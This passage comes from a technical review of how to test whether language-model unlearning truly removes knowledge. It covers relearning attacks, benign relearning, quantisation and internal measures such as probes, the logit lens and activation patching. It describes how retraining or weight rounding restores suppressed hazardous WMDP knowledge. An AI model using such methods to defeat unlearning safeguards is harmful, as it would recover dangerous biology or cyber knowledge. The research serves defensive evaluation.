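The recovery rate includes answers that a model would get right by guessing. To correct for this, one can subtract $c$, the accuracy of a model that knows nothing, from both the numerator and the denominator. The table shows the corrected rate for invented accuracies, with $c$ at 25%.

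| Original model after retraining | Unlearned model after retraining | Recovery rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 90% | 83% |
| 60% | 25% | 42% | 0% |
| 95% | 40% | 42% | 21% |
| 95% | 31% | 33% | 9% |

In the second row, the unlearned model scores no better than chance, yet its recovery rate is 42%. Correcting for chance changes high rates less. If the original model scores 65%, the correction lowers a recovery rate of 88% to about 80%, so the main result still holds.

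But 25% may be too low for $c$, since retraining on multiple-choice questions can teach a model tricks for answering them. The team measured a better value for Random Birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and wrong-answer training had rates below 35%. Since no accuracy exceeds 100%, their accuracy after retraining was also below 35%. That is within the experiment's 5.5-point margin of error of 31.2%, so possibly none of the birthdays returned, although a 35% recovery rate could be misread as a third of them returning.

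There is no such comparison for the pretrained facts. A trick such as picking the longest option could inflate the result for WMDP-Deduped, but not for Years, where every option is a year.

The birthday result also depended on a detail of the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different years, and retraining recovered the answers. After the team replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so that facts learned this way are easier to remove. If so, tests on TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained knowledge.

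Later experiments with the same design gave a similar result for RMU. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), RMU lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on other questions raised it to 54.6%. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) also uses this design but defines recovery as accuracy after retraining minus accuracy after unlearning. The subtraction cancels any constant allowance for guessing. However, a method that lowers accuracy only slightly leaves little to recover, and one that left the model unchanged would get a perfect score of about zero.

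### Training on loosely related text

Sometimes training on merely related text is enough to bring knowledge back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning. They unlearned ten TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a small model, then retrained it on text that never mentions the title "Le Petit Sultan", only another book by the same author. When asked for the author's famous books, the original model named "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model named "Tensor Law", and the retrained model named "Le Petit Sultan" again. Nobody could guess this title, so the weights must have still held it after unlearning, and a comparison with a model that never knew it is hardly necessary.

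In a second experiment, the team made a model unlearn Harry Potter text, then retrained it on passages without any sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". Here too, the model recovered the name. In both experiments, the words missing from the retraining text returned in more than 70% of cases after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

Their results on WMDP are harder to interpret. The retraining text was general information related to the questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers for relevance. In one example the grade fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after retraining. But the unlearned model had produced gibberish, and any fluent answer on the topic would get a higher relevance grade, even if it was wrong.

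*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that recovery depends more on the form of the retraining text than on its topic. On TOFU, text with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten material restored more of that material than text on the same topic did. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, text on the same topic recovered nothing even with long retraining, while structurally similar text needed only a few updates to produce recovery. This suggests that unlearning had blocked answers to questions of a certain form and left the facts in place. It fits less well with the idea that training on related facts reactivates the forgotten ones.

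Training on unrelated text has had mixed effects. According to *Beyond Forgetting*, a few relevant samples fully restored the knowledge, but irrelevant ones did not. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports that unlearned models stayed well below the original model after training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. But O'Brien and colleagues found that training on WikiText quickly undid circuit breaking.

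### When training repairs the whole model

Ataee and Triantafillou gave a range of unlearned models the same short training on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set, then tested them on WMDP and on general questions from MMLU. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.8% on biology, 44.2% on cybersecurity and 65.7% on the general questions. The table shows the model's accuracy after unlearning and after the further training.

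| Unlearning method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% → 69.7% | 27.3% → 42.5% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 26.6% → 24.4% | 24.0% → 25.7% |
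| ATU | 69.8% → 70.5% | 44.1% → 44.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% |

The RMU model regained about 465 biology answers, and fifty documents can hardly contain that many. The last row supports this. ATU, another unlearning method, left its model practically unchanged, so that model serves as an accidental control. It was still getting 30% of the biology questions wrong, yet the training raised its score by less than a point, so the documents taught few new answers. General repair is also an unlikely explanation, because the RMU model's general accuracy did not rise. However, the training did repair some related knowledge. The RMU model's accuracy on nearby biology questions that it was supposed to keep answering rose from 60.0% to 77.5%.

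Gradient ascent left the same model near chance on everything, and the further training did not change that. This result is not evidence that the knowledge was removed, because we cannot tell what a model's weights hold when it cannot answer any questions.

On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent caused a similar collapse, but further training partly reversed it. General accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, and average accuracy on the two WMDP subjects rose from 24.5% to about 41%. The model regained 83% of the general accuracy it had lost and 55% of the lost WMDP accuracy. The training had repaired a broken model, though the WMDP results alone could be mistaken for the reversal of a targeted suppression. Many of the returned facts were probably in the weights all along, since the training documents could not have taught them. But the experiment does not show that unlearning had affected those facts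 in particular, and a repaired model can also answer some questions by elimination without knowing the fact.

### How slowly a model without the knowledge learns

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come closest to showing how fast a model learns pretraining knowledge it never had. The team trained them on the biology texts in the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining, whose safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps in earlier work. Training the filtered models on WikiText did not change their scores on hazardous biology. So an unlearned model that recovers within a few dozen steps probably still had some of the knowledge before the retraining began.

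However, the filter presumably also removed a good deal of ordinary biology. A model that understood the surrounding science and lacked only the hazardous facts might learn them faster, so results from the filtered models may make learning these facts for the first time look slower than it is.

### A network with readable weights

In a language model, the claim that knowledge remained in the weights is always an inference. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied networks small enough to check it. These have two layers and learn a logical formula over true-or-false inputs, such as

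$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \vee (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h) \vee \dots$$

The formula is true if all the variables in at least one bracket are true. Each bracket, called a clause, stands for one piece of knowledge. After training, some first-layer neurons have clearly positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, so a researcher can tell from the weights which clauses the network has stored. Other neurons suppress false positives from variables that do not belong to a clause whose variables are all true.

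The team erased clauses in three ways. Gradient ascent works as it does in language models. The task-vector method trains the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the original on data without the target clause. The new network never learns that clause, so it is close to a retain-only model. The team tuned each method so that the network missed every example of the target clause and still recognised the others. They then retrained the networks for up to 60 steps and counted the steps each one took to recognise 80% of the target examples again. The table gives the median count for formulas whose clauses share no variables. It also gives the cosine distance between the old and new weights, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they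 are at right angles.

| Method | Retrained on the target clause | Retrained on other clauses only | Retrained on all clauses | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) | 9 | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% failed) | 10 | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | all failed | all failed | 0.989–1.013 |

Retraining on the target clause is a poor way to tell which networks still have it. The distilled network had never learned the clause, but it needed only about twice as many steps as the networks that still had it. Retraining on other clauses works much better, because only networks that had kept the target clause recovered it. This supports Deeb and Roger's decision to test on facts that the retraining data leaves out. Recovery from other clauses became easier when clauses shared variables. The task-vector networks then always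 recovered the target clause, needing 6 steps, while 94% of the distilled networks still failed to produce it.

After gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the clause remained in the weights almost unchanged. The large distance after distillation is weaker evidence that the clause was absent, because a new network will store its clauses in different neurons and would probably be just as far from the original even if it had learned the target clause.

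It is not obvious why training on other clauses should bring back the target. The weights might drift at random and happen to leave a shallow erasure behind, or the training might systematically reverse the erasure. To find out, Kodama and colleagues looked at the weights linking each neuron to each clause. Let $d_0$ be the change that would take the erased weights back to the original ones, and $d_f$ the change that retraining actually made. They computed

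$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

where $d_f^{\parallel}$ is the part of $d_f$ that lies along $d_0$. The averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 after the task-vector method and from 0.71 to 1.00 after gradient ascent. Random changes would average about 0.42 for clauses of four variables and 0.29 for clauses of eight, so random drift is a poor explanation. The team concludes that recovery tends to retrace the erasing update and restore the original encoding.

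The high values may have another cause. The variables in a clause play interchangeable roles, so erasing and retraining may each change all their weights by similar amounts. The two changes would then lie along the same line even if retraining had no tendency to restore the old encoding. But the values for the target clause stayed at 0.85 or more when clauses shared variables and the roles were less interchangeable, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

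### When the knowledge does not come back

If retraining doesn't recover knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been the wrong kind. Deeb and Roger point out that their test could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. They tried a fairly hard case by training birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and then unlearning some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts still had to be in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35% on the chosen birthdays and left it at 82% on others, and retraining raised the 35% to 83%. They also recovered knowledge from a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning harder, but only after searching more training settings than usual. With a narrower search, they might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

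The choice of retraining facts can matter just as much. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. In a version of RMU with three parts, the recovery rate for part A on multiple-choice questions was 6% after retraining on part C, 42% after retraining on part B, and 58% after retraining on both. A researcher who retrained only on part C would have concluded that almost all of part A was gone.

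Xiao and colleagues report stronger resistance to retraining. After unlearning with their best combination of techniques, retraining raised accuracy from 25.9% to 31.6% on cybersecurity, from 22.8% to 26.4% on biology and from 25.9% to 30.9% on Years. The original model scored between 57.6% and 68.4% on these sets. The unlearned models had lost at most 1.3 points on MMLU, so their general performance had not collapsed.

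Their explanation starts from the directions in which a model's internal activations vary on the forget set. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, and retraining reverses those changes first. In the team's simplified theory, the share of the change along direction $k$ that $S$ steps of retraining reverse is about

$$1 - e^{-a\sigma_k^2 S}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $a$ is a positive constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, therefore takes the high-variance directions out of the forget loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the others.

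This theory explains slow recovery without assuming that the facts are gone, since they may be intact even if undoing the change takes a hundred times as many steps. The team also argues that the retraining signal averages out along low-variance directions, so even unlimited retraining might not reverse the change. In that case the knowledge could remain in the weights and no retraining test would find it. Removal would produce accuracies of 26% to 32%, but so would a well-placed block.

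### Rounding the weights

Quantisation changes an unlearned model without any training data, by rounding its weights to a coarser grid so that the model takes up less memory. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the grid points are 0.1 apart. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. If this happens to most of the weights, rounding undoes the unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which quantisation restored supposedly unlearned knowledge.

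If rounding the weights brings answers back, that is strong evidence of suppression, because the rounded weights cannot contain more information about an answer than the original weights. Rounding may also reverse general damage, so researchers need to check general accuracy before concluding that unlearning targeted the facts. If no answers return, the unlearning update may have been too large for rounding to erase. Xiao and colleagues did not run this test, and their method might resist retraining but still fail when someone rounds the weights to compress the model.

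## Reading hidden states for remaining knowledge

Retraining and rounding tests both change the model's weights. Researchers can instead leave the weights alone, run the unlearned model on a question from the forget set, and look for the answer in its hidden states. This can show at which layer the answer disappears, which a retraining test cannot. But the claim that a model "still has the answer inside" can mean three different things.

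### Present, decodable and used

An answer is present in a hidden state if some method, however elaborate, could recover it from that state. It is decodable if the later layers of the original model can turn the state into the answer. The unlearned model uses the answer if its output depends on it.

Suppose unlearning rotates all the hidden states at one layer in the same way. A rotation can be reversed, so it destroys no information, and a classifier trained on the rotated states would do as well as one trained on the original states. But the later layers were trained to read each fact from a particular direction, which would now encode something else, so they could not decode the answer even though it is still present.

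Hidden states can also contain a decodable answer that the network doesn't use. In network B from the first section, the original model's later layers could still turn the middle hidden states into "Bergen", but network B's own later layer cancels that answer.

Even without unlearning, a model's hidden states often contain information that the model does not use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists several kinds of information that earlier work had recovered from hidden states, including the right answers to questions that a model answered wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model had chosen a wrong value, a classifier reading the final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. So an answer that is present in the hidden states but missing from the output may not be a trace of unlearning.

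### Probes

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical way to train a probe. For each question, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer, put each after the question, and run the model on both texts. They save the last token's hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at every layer, then fit a logistic regression for each layer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

Researchers fit $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for incorrect ones. They pick the layer that does best on a development set and report its results on separate test questions. The test questions must not share facts with the training questions, or the probe could learn the answers from its training labels. *Inside-Out* (2025) filtered out such overlaps before training a probe on 2,000 questions.

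Even with separate facts, a probe can succeed without detecting any knowledge in the model. It may learn the task itself, using whatever the hidden states contain about the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes did surprisingly well even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The correct label may also be predictable from the input alone. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that seems to detect whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting that the question mentions 2025, a year after the model's training data ended. The remedy is to train a second classifier on the question's year, topic, length and keywords, and to credit the hidden states only with accuracy above that classifier's. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026),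 a classifier using ten features of the visible answer text matched or outperformed hidden-state probes.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) has a fuller set of controls. Its probe reads a hidden state before the model starts answering and predicts whether the model knows the answer. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a known question above an unknown one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.953 on Llama-3.1-8B. Question length alone scored at most 0.58, subject popularity at most 0.60, and the states at layer 0, before the model has processed the text, about 0.5.

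Shuffling the training labels also gave about 0.5. This control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it cannot rule out that a probe trained on real labels learned the task by itself. Random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new questions, so even a very powerful probe trained on them should score near chance. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, a probe predicted a model's final choice on multiple-choice questions 88% of the time, but only 28% of the time after training on random labels.

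For unlearning, the most useful control is to train the same probe on a model that was trained only on the retained data. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the unlearned model is no evidence that anything survived unlearning.

### Image classifiers that forget a class

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran this control on image classifiers. They trained networks on three standard collections of photographs and made them unlearn whole classes, such as all airplanes. Then they froze all but the last layer of each network and trained a new last layer, the probe, on every class, including the forgotten ones. The table shows how often the probe recognised the forgotten classes. With their own last layers, the unlearned networks in the table recognised at most 5.5% of the photographs from those classes.

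| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retain-only | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random-label | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

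Random-label unlearning trains the network on wrong labels for the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the network's own accuracy on that class to 0%, yet the probe still reached 92.5%. That score alone does not prove that the class was merely suppressed, because the probe also reached 77.4% on the retain-only network, which had never seen the class. Features learned from other photographs, such as wings or wheels, presumably help to recognise a new class too. Only the remaining 15 points could come from the original training.

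The results in the other columns vary a lot. When the networks forgot one CIFAR-100 class, the retain-only network scored higher than all the unlearned ones, so the probe provides no evidence of remaining knowledge. The evidence is much stronger for Tiny-ImageNet, where the four unlearned networks scored 24 to 27 points above the retain-only one.

The team also looked at why the outputs fail. The last layer has a weight vector for each class, which normally points in the direction of that class's average features $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$. After unlearning, this remained true for the retained classes but not for the forgotten one. In an idealised model of unlearning by gradient ascent, the forgotten class's vector becomes $-(1-\gamma)\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so it points directly away from that class's average features.

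If that is the main effect, changing the last layer should be enough, and it was. When the team applied random-label unlearning to the last layer alone, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 93.4%. The features were unchanged. This is stronger evidence than the probe results because it shows, without relying on a probe, that a network can lose all accuracy on a class while its hidden layers keep all their information about it.

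Gao and colleagues then propose methods that tie the last layer to the average features. One lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%. They count this as an improvement on the retain-only network, but 31.2% is much too low compared with a network that never learned the class.

### When a probe finds nothing

Probes can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, even though suitable prompts can still elicit the knowledge. RMU pushes the hidden states of all forget-set text at one layer towards a single vector, so a probe at that layer has little information for telling answers apart. Facts stored in later layers remain, but as in network A, the model does not retrieve them for these prompts.

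Sometimes a probe misses information because it is too weak. In *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe was right 32% of the time, while a probe with an attention mechanism was right 88% of the time on the same task. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied small networks in which training on other outputs had weakened the signal for a suppressed output, and stronger probes could still find some of that signal.

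If a probe fails to find the knowledge after unlearning, researchers should check that the same probe can find it in the original model. If it fails there too, its failure after unlearning is not evidence that the knowledge was removed. Researchers can also try stronger probes, other layers and differently worded prompts. Even then, a negative result only covers the hidden states that those prompts produced.

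### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, avoids training a classifier. A language model normally computes its scores for the next token from the final hidden state. The lens applies the same computation to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\phi(\mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

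Here $\phi$ is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the result into one score per token. If "Bergen" has the highest score at layer 20 but not in the output, something in the later layers has overridden it. Researchers can project value vectors in the same way, but they are then reading weights, not hidden states.

The lens is not trained on labels, so it cannot learn the task as a probe can. It can still produce a false positive when the answer is easy to guess, because a model that never learned the fact may also favour the right token. The control is again to apply the lens to a retain-only model.

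False negatives are the larger problem. The lens depends on earlier layers encoding tokens in the same directions as the final layer, and the rotation described earlier would change those directions without destroying any information. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, RMU lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 44.3% to 28.6%, and answers read with the logit lens were also right 28.6% of the time. Yet deleting one direction from the hidden states raised accuracy to 39.8%, and pruning parts of the network raised it to 40.6%, so the lens had failed to detect knowledge that was still in the model.

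One remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a learned linear translation for each layer (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026). Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, use a related lens because unlearning can change the geometry of hidden states without removing what they encode. But training a lens brings back some of the risk of false positives. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, compared how well three lenses identified the layer by which a model's answer is fixed, and the plain logit lens did best. They suspect that the trained lenses can predict a token before the model's own computation has fixed it.

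### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers replace a hidden state in the middle of a run and measure how the output changes. In causal tracing, a well-known version, they save a model's hidden states as it reads "The Space Needle is located in" and predicts "Seattle". They run it again with noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle". Then they repeat the noisy run, restoring one saved state at a time, and note which ones bring "Seattle" back.

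To study unlearning, researchers copy hidden states from one model into another, the recipient. The interpretation of the result depends on what the recipient knows. Kim and colleagues copied states from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on all the TOFU authors into a model trained only on the retain set. Given the preceding words of each answer, the recipient predicted 61% of the forget-set tokens without any copied states, though many of these were presumably ordinary words. With one copied state per token, it predicted all the forget-set tokens. Copying worked from intermediate layers onwards, not just at the last layer, where success is unsurprising because almost nothing remains to be computed. The layer at which it began to work varied widely between tokens. Since the recipient had never learned these facts, the copied state must have contained the answer.

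Kim and colleagues object that this conclusion is harder to draw when the recipient model already stores the fact. Suppose a copied state identifies Mirela Dostan but contains nothing about her birthplace. If the recipient is the original model, it could still output "Bergen" because its own later layers can supply the birthplace. To control for this, researchers can patch states from a retain-only model into the same recipient. If the recipient still outputs "Bergen", the answer is coming from its own layers.

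Patching can also fail in the other direction, when the copied state disrupts the recipient for reasons unrelated to the fact. RMU trains hidden states toward a large random vector, and copying such a state would probably spoil almost any answer. A simple way to check for this is to test whether the recipient can still predict the ordinary words around the fact.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested whether forgotten information could be restored. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many separate features, instead of copying whole states. Most of the approximate unlearning methods it examined left the information recoverable in intermediate layers.

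### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which uses patching to measure how much of a fact unlearning has erased from the hidden states. The score uses the original model, the retain-only model and the unlearned model, and the original always receives the patched hidden states.

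For each TOFU question, the team marked the part of the reference answer that states the fact, such as "Seoul, South Korea" in "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul, South Korea". The model reads the question and the whole answer at once, so it predicts each token of the fact from the correct preceding words. Let $s_t$ be the log-probability that the original model gives to token $t$ of a fact with $T$ tokens.

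In the first stage, the researchers copy the retain-only model's hidden states at layer $l$ into the original model, at the positions from which it predicts the fact. The average drop in log-probability is

$$\Delta^{(1)}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s^{(1)}_{t,l}\right)$$

where $s^{(1)}_{t,l}$ is the log-probability after patching. A large drop means that the original model's states at this layer contain something about the fact that the retain-only model's states lack. The score ignores layers where the drop is 0.05 or less. These are mostly early layers, presumably because the original model can still fetch the fact through attention from earlier words, whose hidden states nobody has replaced.

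The second stage repeats this with states from the unlearned model and gives a drop $\Delta^{(2)}_l$. Dividing the second drop by the first gives the layer erasure ratio, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{LER}_l = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{(2)}_l}{\Delta^{(1)}_l},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The score for a fact is the average of these ratios over the set $K$ of remaining layers, weighted by the first drop:

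$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{l \in K} \Delta^{(1)}_l\,\text{LER}_l}{\sum_{l \in K} \Delta^{(1)}_l}$$

A UDS of 0 means the original model recalls the fact as well with the unlearned model's states as with its own. A score of 1 means those states help it no more than the states of a model that never learned the fact. For a whole model, UDS is the average over facts, so 0.5 can mean that half of the facts are gone or that all of them are half erased. A one-billion-parameter model trained without half of the authors to be forgotten scored 0.496.

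A score of 1 does not establish removal from the weights. Network A would score 1, although its weights still hold the fact.

### One fact with two scores

The same formula can give a logit lens score if we replace each drop with the difference between the lens's readings from the original model and from another model. Lee, Kim and Jo compare the two scores for the answer "historical fiction". The unlearned model was trained with IdkDPO, which makes a model prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The table covers the odd layers, with a dash for each layer below the threshold.

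| Measure | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens, drop for retain-only model | 0.375 | 0.312 | 1.375 | 1.250 | 0.926 | 1.713 |
| Lens, drop for unlearned model | 0.250 | 0.812 | 1.375 | 2.062 | 2.465 | 0.436 |
| Lens, ratio | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.254 |
| Patching, drop for retain-only model | – | 0.053 | 0.346 | 0.838 | 1.299 | 1.713 |
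| Patching, drop for unlearned model | – | −0.059 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.436 |
| Patching, ratio | – | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.230 | 0.254 |

For patching, the odd layers alone give

$$\frac{0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436}{0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713} = \frac{0.862}{4.249} \approx 0.20$$

The score is 0.209 with the even layers included, while the lens gives 0.801, so the two measures give opposite results on whether the fact is mostly erased or mostly intact.

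Lee, Kim and Jo explain the gap by proposing that unlearning moved the answer to directions that the lens does not read, while the original model's later layers could still process the shifted hidden states and recover it. The lens readings fit this explanation. At layer 13, the unlearned model falls 2.465 below the original and the retain-only model falls only 0.926 below it, although limiting the ratio to 1 hides this difference. The answer is therefore harder to read in the unlearned model than in a model that never learned it, which would be odd if unlearning had only removed the fact.

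The objection about recipients that know the fact applies only partly here. At layer 13, the original model could not make up for the retain-only model's states, which caused a drop of 1.299, compared with only 0.299 for the unlearned model's states. So the unlearned states contained something useful that the retain-only states lacked. It could have been the answer or a clue from which the original model's later layers worked out the answer.

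The two measures agree at layer 15 because it is the last layer, after which the original model does only what the lens does. The fact was probably not hidden very deeply, since a drop of 0.436 at this layer means that each token of the fact kept about $e^{-0.436} \approx 65\%$ of its original probability, compared with 18% for the retain-only model. Unless unlearning changed the output weights much, the unlearned model gives "historical fiction" about this probability when given the start of the reference answer. A test that supplied those opening words and checked only the output would probably have found the fact too.

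### Erasure by type of question

The same model can score very differently on different kinds of question. The table shows the average UDS for a model trained in the ordinary way to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" (IdkNLL).

| Type of answer | Questions | Average UDS |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
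| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

The overall average of 0.076 does not show that the result for yes-or-no questions was different. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" changes deeper layers in these questions because it works as a negation of "yes", while it does not negate a name or a title.

A simpler possible explanation for the high score is that it reflects the position of the answer rather than the kind of knowledge. In the test, a yes-or-no answer gives the fact in its first word, where the model has learned to begin "I don't know". For the other types, the model first reads an opening such as "The author's full name is", so the fact comes after the point where it learned to refuse. Putting "The answer is" before "yes" would test this.

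### What the score leaves open

UDS needs a retain-only model to set its scale, but one usually does not exist for pretrained knowledge. Without it, researchers can still rank unlearned models by the drop in the second stage, but they do not know how large a drop complete erasure would cause.

Because the ratio is capped at 1, a model that has unlearned too much can get the same score as one that has forgotten perfectly. A scrambled hidden state could cause a drop several times larger than the retain-only model's and still count as 1. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore recommend checking general performance alongside the score. They tested the score only on TOFU, where the facts are short phrases, so it is unclear how it would work for a long explanation or a skill.

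Finally, UDS measures what the original model can decode from the unlearned model's states. The unlearned model's later layers may cancel the answer or be unable to decode it. Someone who downloads only the unlearned model does not have the original to decode its states, so a low score does not measure how easily that person could extract the answer.

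## Testing the internal measures themselves

The logit lens and activation patching gave opposite results for the same fact in the same model, so at least one of them was measuring something other than whether the fact remained. A measure can correlate with knowledge without measuring it. Heavier unlearning tends to remove more knowledge and distort hidden states more, so a measure of distortion would look like a measure of knowledge until someone found a distorted model that still contained the facts. Researchers have looked for such errors by applying measures to models known to have or lack the knowledge, by checking whether a measure predicts later recovery, and by testing whether training a model to lower a measure also removes the knowledge.

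### Models with and without the facts

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on TOFU. Half learned the facts about the 20 authors in the forget set and half did not. A measure might separate the two groups by detecting how a model was trained rather than whether it knows the facts, so the team varied the training text within each group. The models with the facts learned them from question-answer pairs, paraphrased answers or biographies. The models without them saw the retain set alone, with wrong answers to the forget-set questions, or with biographies of celebrities. The team trained models on each of these six datasets at five learning rates and saved them after 5 and 10 passes through the data.

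The result is an AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen model with the facts above a randomly chosen one without them. Guessing gives 0.5. Lee, Kim and Jo used this design to compare 20 measures, including their own Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). UDS uses patching to estimate how much of a fact unlearning has erased from the hidden states. The table shows eight measures. The other 12, all computed from outputs, had AUCs between 0.707 and 0.902.

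| Measure | What it uses | AUC | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning | Overall score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | Patched hidden states | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 (1st) |
| Truth ratio | Probabilities of true and false answers | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 (16th) |
| Logit lens | Decoded hidden states | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 (2nd) |
| Min-K | Probabilities of an answer's least likely tokens | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 (10th) |
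| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model needs to complete it | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 (3rd) |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 (17th) |
| Fisher information | Sensitivity to changes in the weights | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 (13th) |
| CKA | Similarity of hidden states | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 (20th) |

There are 900 ways to pair a model that has the facts with one that doesn't. UDS ranks about 26 of these pairs in the wrong order, the truth ratio 48 and CKA 317. The ranking of the top-scoring measures is still uncertain. With 30 models in each group, an AUC around 0.95 has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, and the error is probably larger here because the two checkpoints from each training run resemble each other. Exact memorisation, the share of answer tokens that a model predicts correctly, scored 0.90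 in the original comparison by Dorna and colleagues and 0.817 in the later one, a larger difference than that between UDS and the logit lens.

A more serious limitation is that none of the 60 models had undergone unlearning. The models that had learned the facts presumably give them when asked, which would explain why the truth ratio does almost as well as UDS even though it uses only the model's outputs. The comparison shows that a measure can distinguish learned facts from facts never learned, but not that it can detect suppressed knowledge, which is the reason for having internal measures.

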